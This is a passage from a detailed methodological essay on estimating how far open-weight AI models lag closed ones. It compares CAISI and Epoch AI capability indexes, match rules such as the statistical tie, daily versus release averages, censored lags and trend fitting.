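Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI also sets the weights by hand, giving equal weight to each of five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI reports the results as Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

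V4 Pro's results on individual tests were very uneven. It did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a set of research and olympiad problems. It was 14 points behind on CAISI's cybersecurity test, 16 behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6 mostly scored above 90% on the tests where V4 Pro was ahead, which left little room for a higher score, so those results count for less in the fit than the large deficits elsewhere.

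On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's suite included private tests, which tend to show a longer lag. CAISI had also committed to the suite in advance, so it could not have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them. This makes its figure a more trustworthy measure of general ability than DeepSeek's, but the figure still applies only to CAISI's five domains, weighted equally.

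CAISI estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by eight months. This is also an estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models, because the leading American models were closed and V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, was open-weight.

In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out 187 days earlier. That puts the lag at about six months, compared with 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's estimate had been eight months in May, but its tests changed between the two reports. The July fit used 15 benchmarks, none of which tested abstract reasoning. That domain had made up a fifth of the weight in May, and V4 Pro had been weak in it. Dropping it may account for some of the apparent improvement.

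GPT-5 makes a good test of how far such indexes agree, because three of them give a date for the first open-weight model at its level:

| Index | Open-weight models reached GPT-5's level | Time after GPT-5's release |
|---|---|---|
| datamager's scale | January 2026 | about 5 months |
| ECI (May 2026 table) | 20 April 2026, with Kimi K2.6 | 256 days |
| CAISI | 24 April 2026, with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 260 days |

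All three use item response theory, so the method alone can't explain the difference. The agreement between the ECI and CAISI carries some weight because CAISI ran its own tests, including several it had designed. datamager's scale relies entirely on the evaluations that Artificial Analysis chose.

But the three indexes may agree more closely than their dates suggest. Datamager's date is probably based on Kimi K2.5, which came out on 27 January 2026. That model scored 148.2 on the ECI, with a 90% interval of 145.1 to 154.6. This was only 1.8 points below GPT-5, but because it fell short, the ECI's date for reaching GPT-5's level is almost three months later.

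## When an open model counts as having caught up

Open-weight models took 173 days to catch up with GPT-5 on the ECI if Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly lower, counts as a match. Requiring a higher score makes Kimi K2.6 the first match and lengthens the lag to 256 days. Both estimates can use the same scores and dates, since they differ only in what counts as a match.

### Three match rules

The simplest rule requires the open-weight model to score at least as high as the closed one. The formula D − T uses this rule, as do *How far behind is open-source AI?* and *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post that repeats the calculation on the ECI. Anyone with a table of scores can check the result.

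The drawback is that a near miss counts as a failure. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, GLM-5.1 has 149.94 points, just short of GPT-5's 150.00. The first open-weight model to catch up is therefore Kimi K2.6, released 13 days after GLM-5.1 and 256 days after GPT-5. In the September table, a refit raised GLM-5.1 to 150.85, which shortens the lag to 243 days.

A more lenient rule accepts a statistical tie. The open-weight model counts as a match unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant, meaning too large to explain by chance.

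An estimator can also count an open model as having caught up once it reaches a set share of the closed model's score, such as 90%. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, or 85% of Claude Fable 5's score of 60. The two models came out a week apart, so the lag is one week with a cut-off of 85%, but with a cut-off of 90%, GLM-5.2 doesn't count as having caught up.

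Expressing one model's ECI score as a percentage of another's is not meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. GLM-5.2's score is 94% of Fable 5's, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 points from every model's score, that figure would drop to 83% without any change in the models. On the original scale, R1's score is 93% of GPT-5's, even though R1 came out 199 days before GPT-5.

Shares of the closed model's score work better as a threshold on a scale with a real zero, such as the percentage of tasks solved, but they can still mislead. An open model that scores 81% reaches nine-tenths of a closed model's 90%, yet it fails almost twice as many tasks (19% versus 10%).

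### Epoch AI's study of May 2026

Epoch AI used the tie rule for its estimate that open-weight models were four months behind in early 2026. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, whom Epoch AI lists as the study's authors, worked through these steps:

1. For each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May, they found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score released by then.
2. They drew a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with replacement, so that some results appeared more than once and others not at all. They refitted the index to this set and repeated the process many times. Statisticians call these sets bootstrap samples, and the spread of a model's scores across them shows how much its score depends on the particular results available.
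3. Within each sample, they compared the open-weight model's score with the score of every model that had once held the record.
4. They counted a match with a former record holder if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the samples.
5. They found the last date on which the leading model was still one that the open-weight model matched. The time since that date was the lag for the day, and they averaged the daily lags.

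The average lag was four months, but it rose to six when the open-weight model's main score, or point estimate, had to be higher than the closed model's. Changing the match rule alone lengthened the estimated lag by half. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the two-month difference corresponds to about 2.3 points, which is roughly how far below a closed model an open-weight model could score and still count as a match under the looser rule.

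Readers can check the six-month figure approximately against the scores that Epoch AI published with the study:

| Dates in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model above it | Lag over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 260 to 285 days |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5, then GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 173 to 255 days |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 153 to 191 days |

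The average lag over all 148 days is 213 days, or seven months rather than six. The published scores may come from a slightly different fit than the study's. The four-month figure is harder to check because it depends on the bootstrap samples as well as the scores.

Epoch AI adds that private benchmarks and unreleased closed models would both tend to show a longer lag.

### Why a tie does not show equality

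Suppose an open-weight model beats a closed one in 6% of the samples and loses in the other 94%. The tie rule counts it as having caught up, although the closed model is very probably better. The test shows only that the evidence for a difference falls just short of the usual standard. In describing its method, Epoch AI writes that such a model has "plausibly caught up", but the study's title gives the lag as four months without any qualification.

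Noise makes ties easier. If the errors in the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an open-weight model ties with a closed one as long as its shortfall is no larger than

allowance = 1.645 × √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × ρ × s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The 1.645 comes from the 5% cut-off. If both scores have a standard error of one point and the errors are unrelated, the allowance is 2.3 points, or two months at 14 points a year. If both standard errors are two points, the allowance is 4.7 points, or four months. Doubling the standard errors would therefore shorten the estimated lag by another two months, even if the models stayed the same.

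A model with few test results can therefore look closer to the frontier than a thoroughly tested one. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, came out two weeks after GPT-5 and scored 138.9 in the May table, 11 points below GPT-5. But its 90% interval ran up to 150.7, above GPT-5's score. Epoch AI's method somewhat reduces this risk by testing only the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day, which at the time was Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

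Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a cheap drug is as good as an expensive one. They decide in advance how much worse the cheap drug can be, then look for strong evidence that the true shortfall is smaller. Someone estimating the lag could likewise require the open-weight model to score no more than two points below the closed one in at least 95% of the samples.

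Under this rule, noisier scores make it harder for an open-weight model to count as having caught up. Suppose an open-weight model scores half a point below its closed rival, and each score has a standard error of one point. The model easily passes the tie rule but fails the stricter one, because the true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 2.8 points.

### How long o3 stayed ahead

OpenAI's o3 shows how far apart these rules can be. Here are the open-weight models that matter most, with their scores and 90% intervals from the two tables:

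| Model | Days after o3's release | ECI, May 2026 | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | 0 | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| R1 | −86 | 139.9 (137.4–145.2) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| R1, May 2025 update | 42 | 142.2 (139.2–148.2) | 142.0 (140.0–143.4) |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 100 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 204 | 145.6 (142.4–152.1) | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) |
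| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 229 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) | 146.5 (144.8–147.7) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 286 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) | 148.2 (146.7–149.4) |

If an open-weight model must score higher than o3 to count as having caught up, the lag is 286 days on both tables. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model with an ECI score to pass o3. A few models have no score, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant released on the same day as V3.2. If it was better than o3, the true lag is at most 229 days.

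A reader who looks only for overlapping intervals could instead choose models with very different lags. In the May table, most of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's interval lies inside o3's, which suggests a lag of 100 days. The May update of R1 also passes this test, after 42 days. So does the original R1, whose interval just reaches o3's although it scored seven points lower. The original R1 came out 86 days before o3, so this test would imply that open-weight models had caught up with o3 before its release.

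Overlap is a much looser test than the one Epoch AI used. Epoch AI compared the two models within each sample, and an invented example shows why that matters:

| Sample | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 144 |
| 2 | 147 | 146 |
| 3 | 149 | 148 |
| 4 | 151 | 150 |

The closed model's scores range from 145 to 151 and the open-weight model's from 144 to 150, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Yet the closed model scores higher in every sample. Most of the variation affects both models equally, so it cancels out in a paired comparison.

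Something like this probably happened in the May table. It gives GPT-5 an interval of 146.4 to 157.6, even though GPT-5 is one of the two models Epoch AI uses to fix the scale. The most likely explanation is that the whole scale moved from sample to sample. By September, GPT-5 no longer had an interval, and o3's had shrunk from ten points to three. With the narrower intervals, neither version of R1 overlaps with o3, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking becomes the first open-weight model that does. The date of the first overlap moved by more than six months, even though o3's score barely changed.

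The September intervals also allow a rough version of the paired test. They imply standard errors of about 1.0 points for o3 and 1.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 2.3 points lower. If the errors are unrelated, the allowance is 2.9 points, so the two models tie and the lag is 100 days. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the allowance falls to 2.2 points, Qwen3-235B-Thinking narrowly misses a tie, and the first open model to tie is Kimi K2 Thinking, after 204 days. Determining the actual correlation would require the bootstrap samples.

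### The staircase problem

Even with a match rule in place, an estimator has to decide where to start counting when an open-weight model lands between two steps of the closed staircase. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in the May table, above GPT-5 and below Gemini 3 Pro. Between those two, one more closed model had set a record, GPT-5 Pro:

| Closed record | ECI, May 2026 | Release date | Days until Kimi K2.6 |
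|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | 256 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.2 | 7 October 2025 | 195 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | 153 |

The formula D − T puts Kimi K2.6 153 days behind Gemini 3 Pro. Like R1's 34 days behind o1, this is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, not the time an open model took to catch up, because Kimi K2.6 scored almost two points below Gemini 3 Pro. On the September scores, the first open-weight model to pass Gemini 3 Pro was Kimi K3, whose weights were released 251 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

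Open-weight models took 256 days, from August to April, to exceed the level GPT-5 had set. But that figure overstates the age of Kimi K2.6's own level, because Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5. To measure that age, the count should start no earlier than GPT-5 Pro, the most recent record that Kimi K2.6 had passed. An estimator who excludes Pro versions loses this intermediate starting point and has to choose between 153 and 256 days.

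If closed models had improved smoothly, they would have reached 151.6 points between the releases of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag would be between 153 and 195 days. A straight line between the two models crosses 151.6 on about 25 October, which gives a lag of 177 days. The line is only a convenient assumption and doesn't describe any laboratory's actual progress, since GPT-5 Pro came from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Pro from Google.

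The range of lag estimates shrinks when closed developers release models more often. In the September table, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out four weeks apart. The lag to the release of K3's weights is 172 days from GPT-5.3 Codex or 144 days from GPT-5.4 Pro.

The same problem affects cybersecurity estimates. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks. That puts it 151 days behind counting from Opus 4.5, or 260 days (about eight and a half months) counting from GPT-5. AISI counts models that perform similarly as a match and gives an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. The lag counted from GPT-5 falls outside that range.

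*How far behind are open models?* uses fixed thresholds, which give one lag estimate for each score. But the estimate can change abruptly from one threshold to the next. For Kimi K2.6, the lag is 256 days at a threshold of 150.0, 195 days at 150.2 and 153 days at 151.0. Raising the threshold by one point, which is far less than the margin of error, shortens the estimated lag by more than three months.

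Epoch AI's method makes two defensible choices that shorten the measured lag. It starts each day's count when a significantly better closed model takes the lead, rather than when the last matched model came out. Its tie rule can then move the start later still. If Kimi K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro but not with the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, the count starts on 11 December 2025 and the lag on Kimi K2.6's release day is 130 days. Readers who want to know how long a particular closed model stayed ahead should expect a figure well above four months.

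### Which rule suits which question

| Question | Match rule | Count from |
|---|---|---|
| How old is the level that open-weight models have reached? | Equal or higher score | First closed model at or above that score |
| How long did a particular closed model stay ahead? | Equal or higher score | That model's release |
| When could a buyer replace a closed model with little risk of worse results? | Shortfall smaller than a chosen margin, with strong evidence | That model's release |
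| When might a dangerous ability first have become available to download? | Statistical tie | First closed model with that ability |
| When was an open-weight model good enough for a particular job? | Fixed score, or share of the closed score, on a test of that job | First closed model to meet the same standard |

The buyer and the security analyst need different rules because their mistakes have different consequences. A buyer who switches to an open model too early gets worse work, so it makes sense to wait for good evidence. A security analyst who recognises a match too late may leave defenders unprepared, so even a plausible match is worth acting on. Under the tie rule, poor data lead to an earlier date, which is an advantage for the analyst.

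For a general estimate, the better default is to count an open-weight model as caught up when its score equals or exceeds the closed model's. Limited testing doesn't make this standard easier to meet, and readers can reproduce the result from a table of scores. Its weakness is that a model can fall just short, as GLM-5.1 did against GPT-5, so researchers should also report how the date would change if the open-weight model had scored a point or two higher.

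## Release-day lag, current lag and averages over time

Two estimators can use the same release dates, scores and model matches and still report different lags if they measure on different days. On the Progress Index, Raschka matched Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its score did not change, but the lag grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time.

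The 64 days are the release-day lag, D − T. The 93 days are the current lag:

current lag = today's date − T

Here T is the date for today's best open-weight model. T stays the same until a better one comes out, so the current lag grows by one day each day.

### How the current lag rises and falls

Open-weight models are best compared by their lags on the same day. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, 111 days more than K3.1 Pro's release-day lag of 64 days. But on 3 December the two lags were 177 and 93 days. The difference of 84 days is the time between the releases of the closed models they matched, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 respectively. The other 27 days arise because the two release-day lags were measured 27 days apart.

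Release-day lags also leave out what happens between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model set a record in the meantime, the lag rose from 95 days to 195, more than six months, before K3.1 Pro's release reduced it to 64.

Headline figures go out of date for the same reason. The chart in *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives 3.4 months for the "best open today", but its data are from the day after GLM-5.2's release. Unless another open-weight model overtook GLM-5.2 before K3's weights came out in July, the lag had reached 4.7 months by then.

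A new open-weight record doesn't always reduce the lag. GLM-5.1 overtook Kimi K2.5 on the ECI on 7 April 2026, but GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach each of their scores, so the lag rose from 242 days to 243, as it would have without GLM-5.1.

### Why a daily average is higher

The lag behaves like the age of sensor data in a network. The latest reading gets older until a new one arrives, and the new one is already slightly old because it took time to travel. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting sawtooth pattern, in which the age rises steadily and drops at each delivery. Here, a delivery is an open-weight release that sets a new record, and the age on delivery is the release-day lag.

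Suppose an open-weight model has a release-day lag of L days, and the next record comes I days later. The lag climbs in a straight line from L to L + I, so its average over the interval is L + I ÷ 2. If every interval has the same length, then

average over days = average release-day lag + I ÷ 2

If the release-day lag is 100 days and a new record is set every 60 days, the current lag ranges from 100 to 160 days and averages 130.

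Uneven intervals raise the average further, because long waits take up more of the calendar. The general formula, which Yates and colleagues derive from the area under the sawtooth, is

average over days = Σ (L × I + I² ÷ 2) ÷ Σ I

If every release-day lag is 100 days, the average lag over time is 130 days when the two intervals between releases are 60 days each, and 143 days when they are 20 and 100 days. The average rises further when long intervals follow releases with long lags.

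The lag in ECI scores averages 213 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 if ties don't count as matches. Three open-weight models set records in that time, with release-day lags of 173 days (Kimi K2.5), 243 (GLM-5.1) and 153 (Kimi K2.6), which average 190. The difference between the two averages is 23 days, close to the expected 25 or so, which is half the typical interval between records.

### Days, releases and score levels

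An estimator can also average over score levels, giving every point on the scale the same weight:

| Average over | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Days | How far behind are open-weight models on a typical day? | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Releases | How far behind is a typical record open-weight model when it comes out? | The 23 records in *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Score levels | How long does a typical point of progress stay exclusive to closed models? | Epoch AI, October 2025 |

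If closed models improve at a steady pace, averaging over score levels gives the same result as averaging over days. Each open-weight record then matches a band of scores that closed models reached between L and L + I days earlier, and the average lag over that band is again L + I/2.

Averaging the lag over score levels and averaging it over releases give different results when closed models improve in leaps, because a large leap covers more score levels and so gets more weight in the first average. Suppose closed models gain 10 points at once and open-weight models match them after 3 months. A later gain of 2 points takes 9 months to match. The average over score levels is (10 × 3 + 2 × 9) ÷ 12, or 4 months, while the plain average of the two lags is 6 months.

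The average over releases depends on how often developers release models. A developer who publishes three slightly better models in a month adds three lags to the average, although the models available to users have barely improved. Averaging over days avoids this problem, as do Dborin's monthly samples, but the choice of start and end dates can change both results a good deal.

### Epoch AI's study of October 2025

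Epoch AI's first study of the lag on the ECI covered January 2023 to October 2025 and averaged the lag over score levels. For each score that both groups had reached, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The study's headline gives it as 3 months.

As in the later study, an open-weight model counted as matching a closed model's score if the two were statistically tied. DeepSeek-V2 lagged GPT-4 by about 14 months, four times the average lag, so open-weight models must have matched many other scores much faster.

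The study also reports an average score gap of 7 points, with a 90% interval of 0 to 14, which is hard to reconcile with its lag estimate of 3.5 months. The closed frontier rose from 126 points with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5, or about 10 points a year. At that pace, 7 points correspond to more than eight months. The tie rule probably explains part of the discrepancy, since it shortens the estimated lag.

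Scores that open-weight models had not yet matched probably explain some of the rest. In the October table, the best open-weight model, the May 2025 update of R1, had 139.6 points, while GPT-5 had 150.0. This difference adds to the score gap every day it persists, but most of those ten points had no open-weight match, so they had no lag to include in the average. OpenAI's o3, with 144.2 points, was still unmatched more than five months after its release.

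Epoch AI warned that the latest part of the gap probably looked too large, because it didn't yet have enough test results to score newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. The warning was right, but gpt-oss-120b was the wrong example. In the May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores slightly below the updated R1, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released by Alibaba in July 2025, scores 3.6 points above it. So by October, open-weight models had already matched some of the scores they seemed not to have reached, but the table didn't yet show it.

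### Whether the lag widened in 2026

Epoch AI described its four-month average for early 2026 as slightly larger than the October figure. The difference is half a month if the October figure is 3.5 months and one month if it is 3. Four months is well within the October interval.

The choice of window alone could account for half a month. Again without ties, the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 is 213 days. Starting on 27 January instead lowers it to 201, while keeping the original start and stopping on 19 April raises it to 228. Both shorter windows are reasonable, but their averages differ by almost a month.

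The tie rule also distorts the comparison. Treating a 2.3-point shortfall as a tie omits two months of lag at the recent pace of 14 points a year, but 4.6 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models. The first study includes the slow period, so ties probably shortened its average lag more. That could make the lag seem to grow between the studies even if it had not.

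The average score gap rose from 7 points to 8, but when each gap is converted to time at its own period's rate of progress, the lag fell from about eight months to about seven.

A fairer test uses one table, one match rule and the same months of each year. Here are the daily averages for 1 January to 28 May on Epoch AI's scores of May 2026, requiring an equal or higher score:

| Year | Best open-weight models | First closed models at that level | Average lag |
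|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All below GPT-4 | GPT-4 or earlier | at least 12 months |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, then R1 and others below o1 | o1-preview and o1-mini, then o1 | 3.3 months |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 | o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 months |

By this measure, the lag more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, but it was still much shorter than in early 2024. An average for 2023 to 2025 combines the long lags of the GPT-4 period with the short ones after R1, so it is a poor baseline for judging the lag in 2026.

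The 2025 figure probably understates the lag of open-weight models, because it matches R1 with the month-old o1, even though no open-weight model reached o1's score until July. Some of the apparent widening therefore comes from where R1's score happened to fall relative to the steps in closed models' best scores.

The trend may also have reversed since May. Interconnects expected Kimi K3 to bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1. Mozilla reported a five-point gap on the ECI, smaller than Epoch AI's average of eight. But Mozilla's figure is for a single day, five weeks after K3's weights came out, and a one-day gap can easily be smaller than the average over several months.

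### Looking back and looking forward

Estimates of the lag usually start with an open-weight model and look back to when closed models had the same score. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, where it matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This result does not mean that open-weight models will match today's closed models in six to seven months.

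A forward view starts from a closed model and counts the days until an open-weight model matches it. Epidemiologists also distinguish forward from backward views when they measure the time from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to group the cases. Researchers can take everyone infected in one week and wait for symptoms, or take everyone who fell ill in one week and look back to when they were infected.

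A completed lag has the same length in the forward and backward views but appears at different dates. The 130-day lag between o1-preview and R1 appears at September 2024 in the forward view and at January 2025 in the backward view. Charts that use different views can therefore show the same lag four months apart.

The averages can also differ. Charniga and colleagues explain that delays seem short when measured by looking back during a growing epidemic, because recent infections outnumber older ones. An average over score levels has the same bias when closed-model progress speeds up, because more of the newly matched points then come from recent closed releases.

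The low points of the sawtooth are the release-day lags, and the high points show how long a closed model stayed ahead. On the ECI, for example, the lag had reached 255 days by the day before Kimi K2.6 came out. The high points are therefore more useful for estimating how long a new closed model will keep its advantage.

Here is the forward view for five closed models that set records on the ECI, using the scores of September 2026:

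| Closed model | Release date | First open-weight model to pass it | Days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | R1 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 220 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 251 |

The last four closed models each stayed ahead of open-weight models for seven to nine and a half months, with no clear trend. A buyer who read that open-weight models were four months behind, and expected to replace Gemini 3 Pro with one in four months, would have waited twice that long.

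### Scores that nobody has matched yet

A serious drawback of the forward view is that the newest closed models have no completed lag. Kimi K3 also passed GPT-5.3 Codex, 172 days after that model's release on 5 February 2026. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro's 251 days is not good evidence that the lag is shrinking, because no completed lag behind GPT-5.3 Codex could have been longer than 172 days when K3's weights appeared. GPT-5.4 Pro, released four weeks after GPT-5.3 Codex, was still ahead of K3 after 144 days. An average of completed lags would include the 172 days but leave out GPT-5.4 Pro.

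Leaving out unfinished cases can cause large errors. Charniga and colleagues cite an early 2020 estimate of COVID-19's average incubation period that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. People with long incubation periods had not yet fallen ill, so they were missing from the data. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14.

An invented example shows how the same error affects the lag. Suppose it is now month 33:

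| Score level | Closed models reached it | Open-weight models matched it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 |
| B | Month 3 | Month 13 | 10 |
| C | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 |
| D | Month 15 | Month 25 | 10 |
| E | Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 |
| F | Month 27 | Not yet | more than 6 |

The average lag is 7 months both for levels that closed models reached in the first year and for those they reached in the second. The third-year average depends on how we treat level F, which open-weight models have not matched after 6 months. Dropping F gives an average of 4 months, which makes open-weight models seem to be catching up faster. With F included, the average would be 5 months even if an open-weight model matched it today, and it will be 7 months if F takes 10 months, as B and D did.

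Statisticians call F a censored observation, because they know only that its lag is longer than 6 months. They can still use that information. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, works through the waiting times in order:

1. All six levels went unmatched for the first 4 months.
2. At 4 months, open-weight models matched three of the six, leaving half unmatched.
3. At 6 months, F leaves the calculation, because nobody knows what happens to it after that.
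4. At 10 months, open-weight models matched both of the remaining levels.

All the levels therefore count for the first 4 months and half of them count for the next 6, so the average is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 months. Dropping F would lower the average to 6.4 months, and treating F's 6 months as a completed lag would lower it to 6.3.

Closed models' scores are usually public from the start, whereas health authorities may not learn of an infection until the patient has symptoms. Researchers can therefore easily list the scores that no open model has matched and how long each has gone unmatched. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* does this for WeirdML, and any average should count its unmatched o1 result as "more than 11 months".

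The correction assumes that an unmatched score has the same chance of being matched as earlier scores that had gone unmatched for just as long. If closed developers have found a method that is unusually hard to copy, the true lag will be longer than the estimate. It will be shorter if an open developer is about to release a model that is much better than its predecessors. One strong open-weight release can also match several levels on the same day, so six levels contain less information than six independent cases would.

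## Measuring the distance between fitted trends

The threshold method leaves out most of the available scores because it calculates each lag from one open-weight model and the first closed model to reach its level. The curve-shift method uses more of them by fitting one line to the closed models' record scores and another to the open-weight models' records, then measuring how far apart the lines are in time. CAISI draws similar trends but groups the models by country. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reproduces a CAISI chart of cybersecurity scores since early 2025, in which the Chinese line rises but stays below the American one.

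If the two lines are parallel, the lag is the same at every score, and the usual conversion from a score gap is exact:

lag = score gap ÷ rate of progress

The right kind of line depends on the scale. A straight line suits an index such as the ECI reasonably well. Some measures grow by a constant percentage instead, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete. For these, the estimator fits a line to the logarithm, the gap becomes a ratio, and the rate becomes a doubling time:

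lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

If closed models can handle tasks four times as long as open-weight models can, and that length doubles every 5 months, the lag is 10 months.

Percentage scores can't exceed 100, so their trends need an S-shaped logistic curve. Fitting one is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score. Suppose closed models score 80%, open-weight models score 60%, and the log-odds of both rise by 0.15 a month. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, a difference of 0.98, so the lag is about 6.5 months. At the same pace, scores of 96% and 91% would be almost 6 months apart, although they differ by only five points instead of 20.

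### What eight ECI points are worth in months

Epoch AI compared its average gap of 8 points in early 2026 to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. That interval is hard to reconcile with the four-month lag in the same study.

GPT-5.5 wasn't quite the frontier, because GPT-5.5 Pro came out on the same day and scored 159.35. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the record rose by 9.35 points, or 1.1 points a month. At that pace, 8 points take 7.3 months. But a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two:

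| Source of the rate | Points a month | Time for 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 8.3 months |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.10 | 7.3 months |
| GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 1.41 | 5.7 months |
| Line fitted to records since April 2024 | 1.29 | 6.2 months |

GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.2 points more than GPT-5 but came out two months later. Starting from it makes progress look much faster.

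The fitted rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two straight segments, and the fit was best when they joined at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards (90% interval 13 to 18). At the rates in that interval, 8 points correspond to 5.3 to 7.4 months of progress.

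The estimated lag depends on the shape of the fitted line. At the earlier pace, 8 points would take 11.5 months, and a single line through all four years would give a result between that and the estimate from the later pace. Two segments are the better choice because they fitted better than one line in about 90% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets on one standard measure and 80% on another. Applying the later slope to 2026 still assumes that the pace continued after the data ended.

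All these conversions are well above four months, mainly because of the match rule. The converted gap has no tie rule, and it agrees with the six- and seven-month lags that Epoch AI's data give without ties.

Uneven progress accounts for smaller differences, which are easiest to see on single days:

| Date in 2026 | Score gap | Gap ÷ 1.1 points a month | Threshold lag without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
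| 26 January | 7.73 | 7.0 months | 9.4 months |
| 27 January | 5.97 | 5.4 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 April | 9.51 | 8.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 28 May | 7.75 | 7.0 months | 6.3 months |

Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January and raised the best open-weight score by 1.8 points. This reduced the threshold lag by 3.7 months, because the matching closed model changed from o3 to GPT-5. The converted lag fell by only 1.6 months because it assumes that closed models improved at a constant pace, whereas they had gained less than three points in the almost four months between o3 and GPT-5.

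### Mozilla's fit to task lengths

Mozilla got its 4.4-month estimate by fitting trends to the time horizons that METR publishes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not the model. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

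METR has each model attempt every task several times, then fits this curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of four-hour tasks.

METR compares models over time by fitting an exponential trend to their horizons. It tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted worse. It also rejected a logistic trend, because growth hasn't slowed yet and small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

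Mozilla's doubling times are 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open-weight ones. Its lag of 4.4 months equals 0.80 doublings at the closed-model rate, which implies that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models do (2^0.80 = 1.74).

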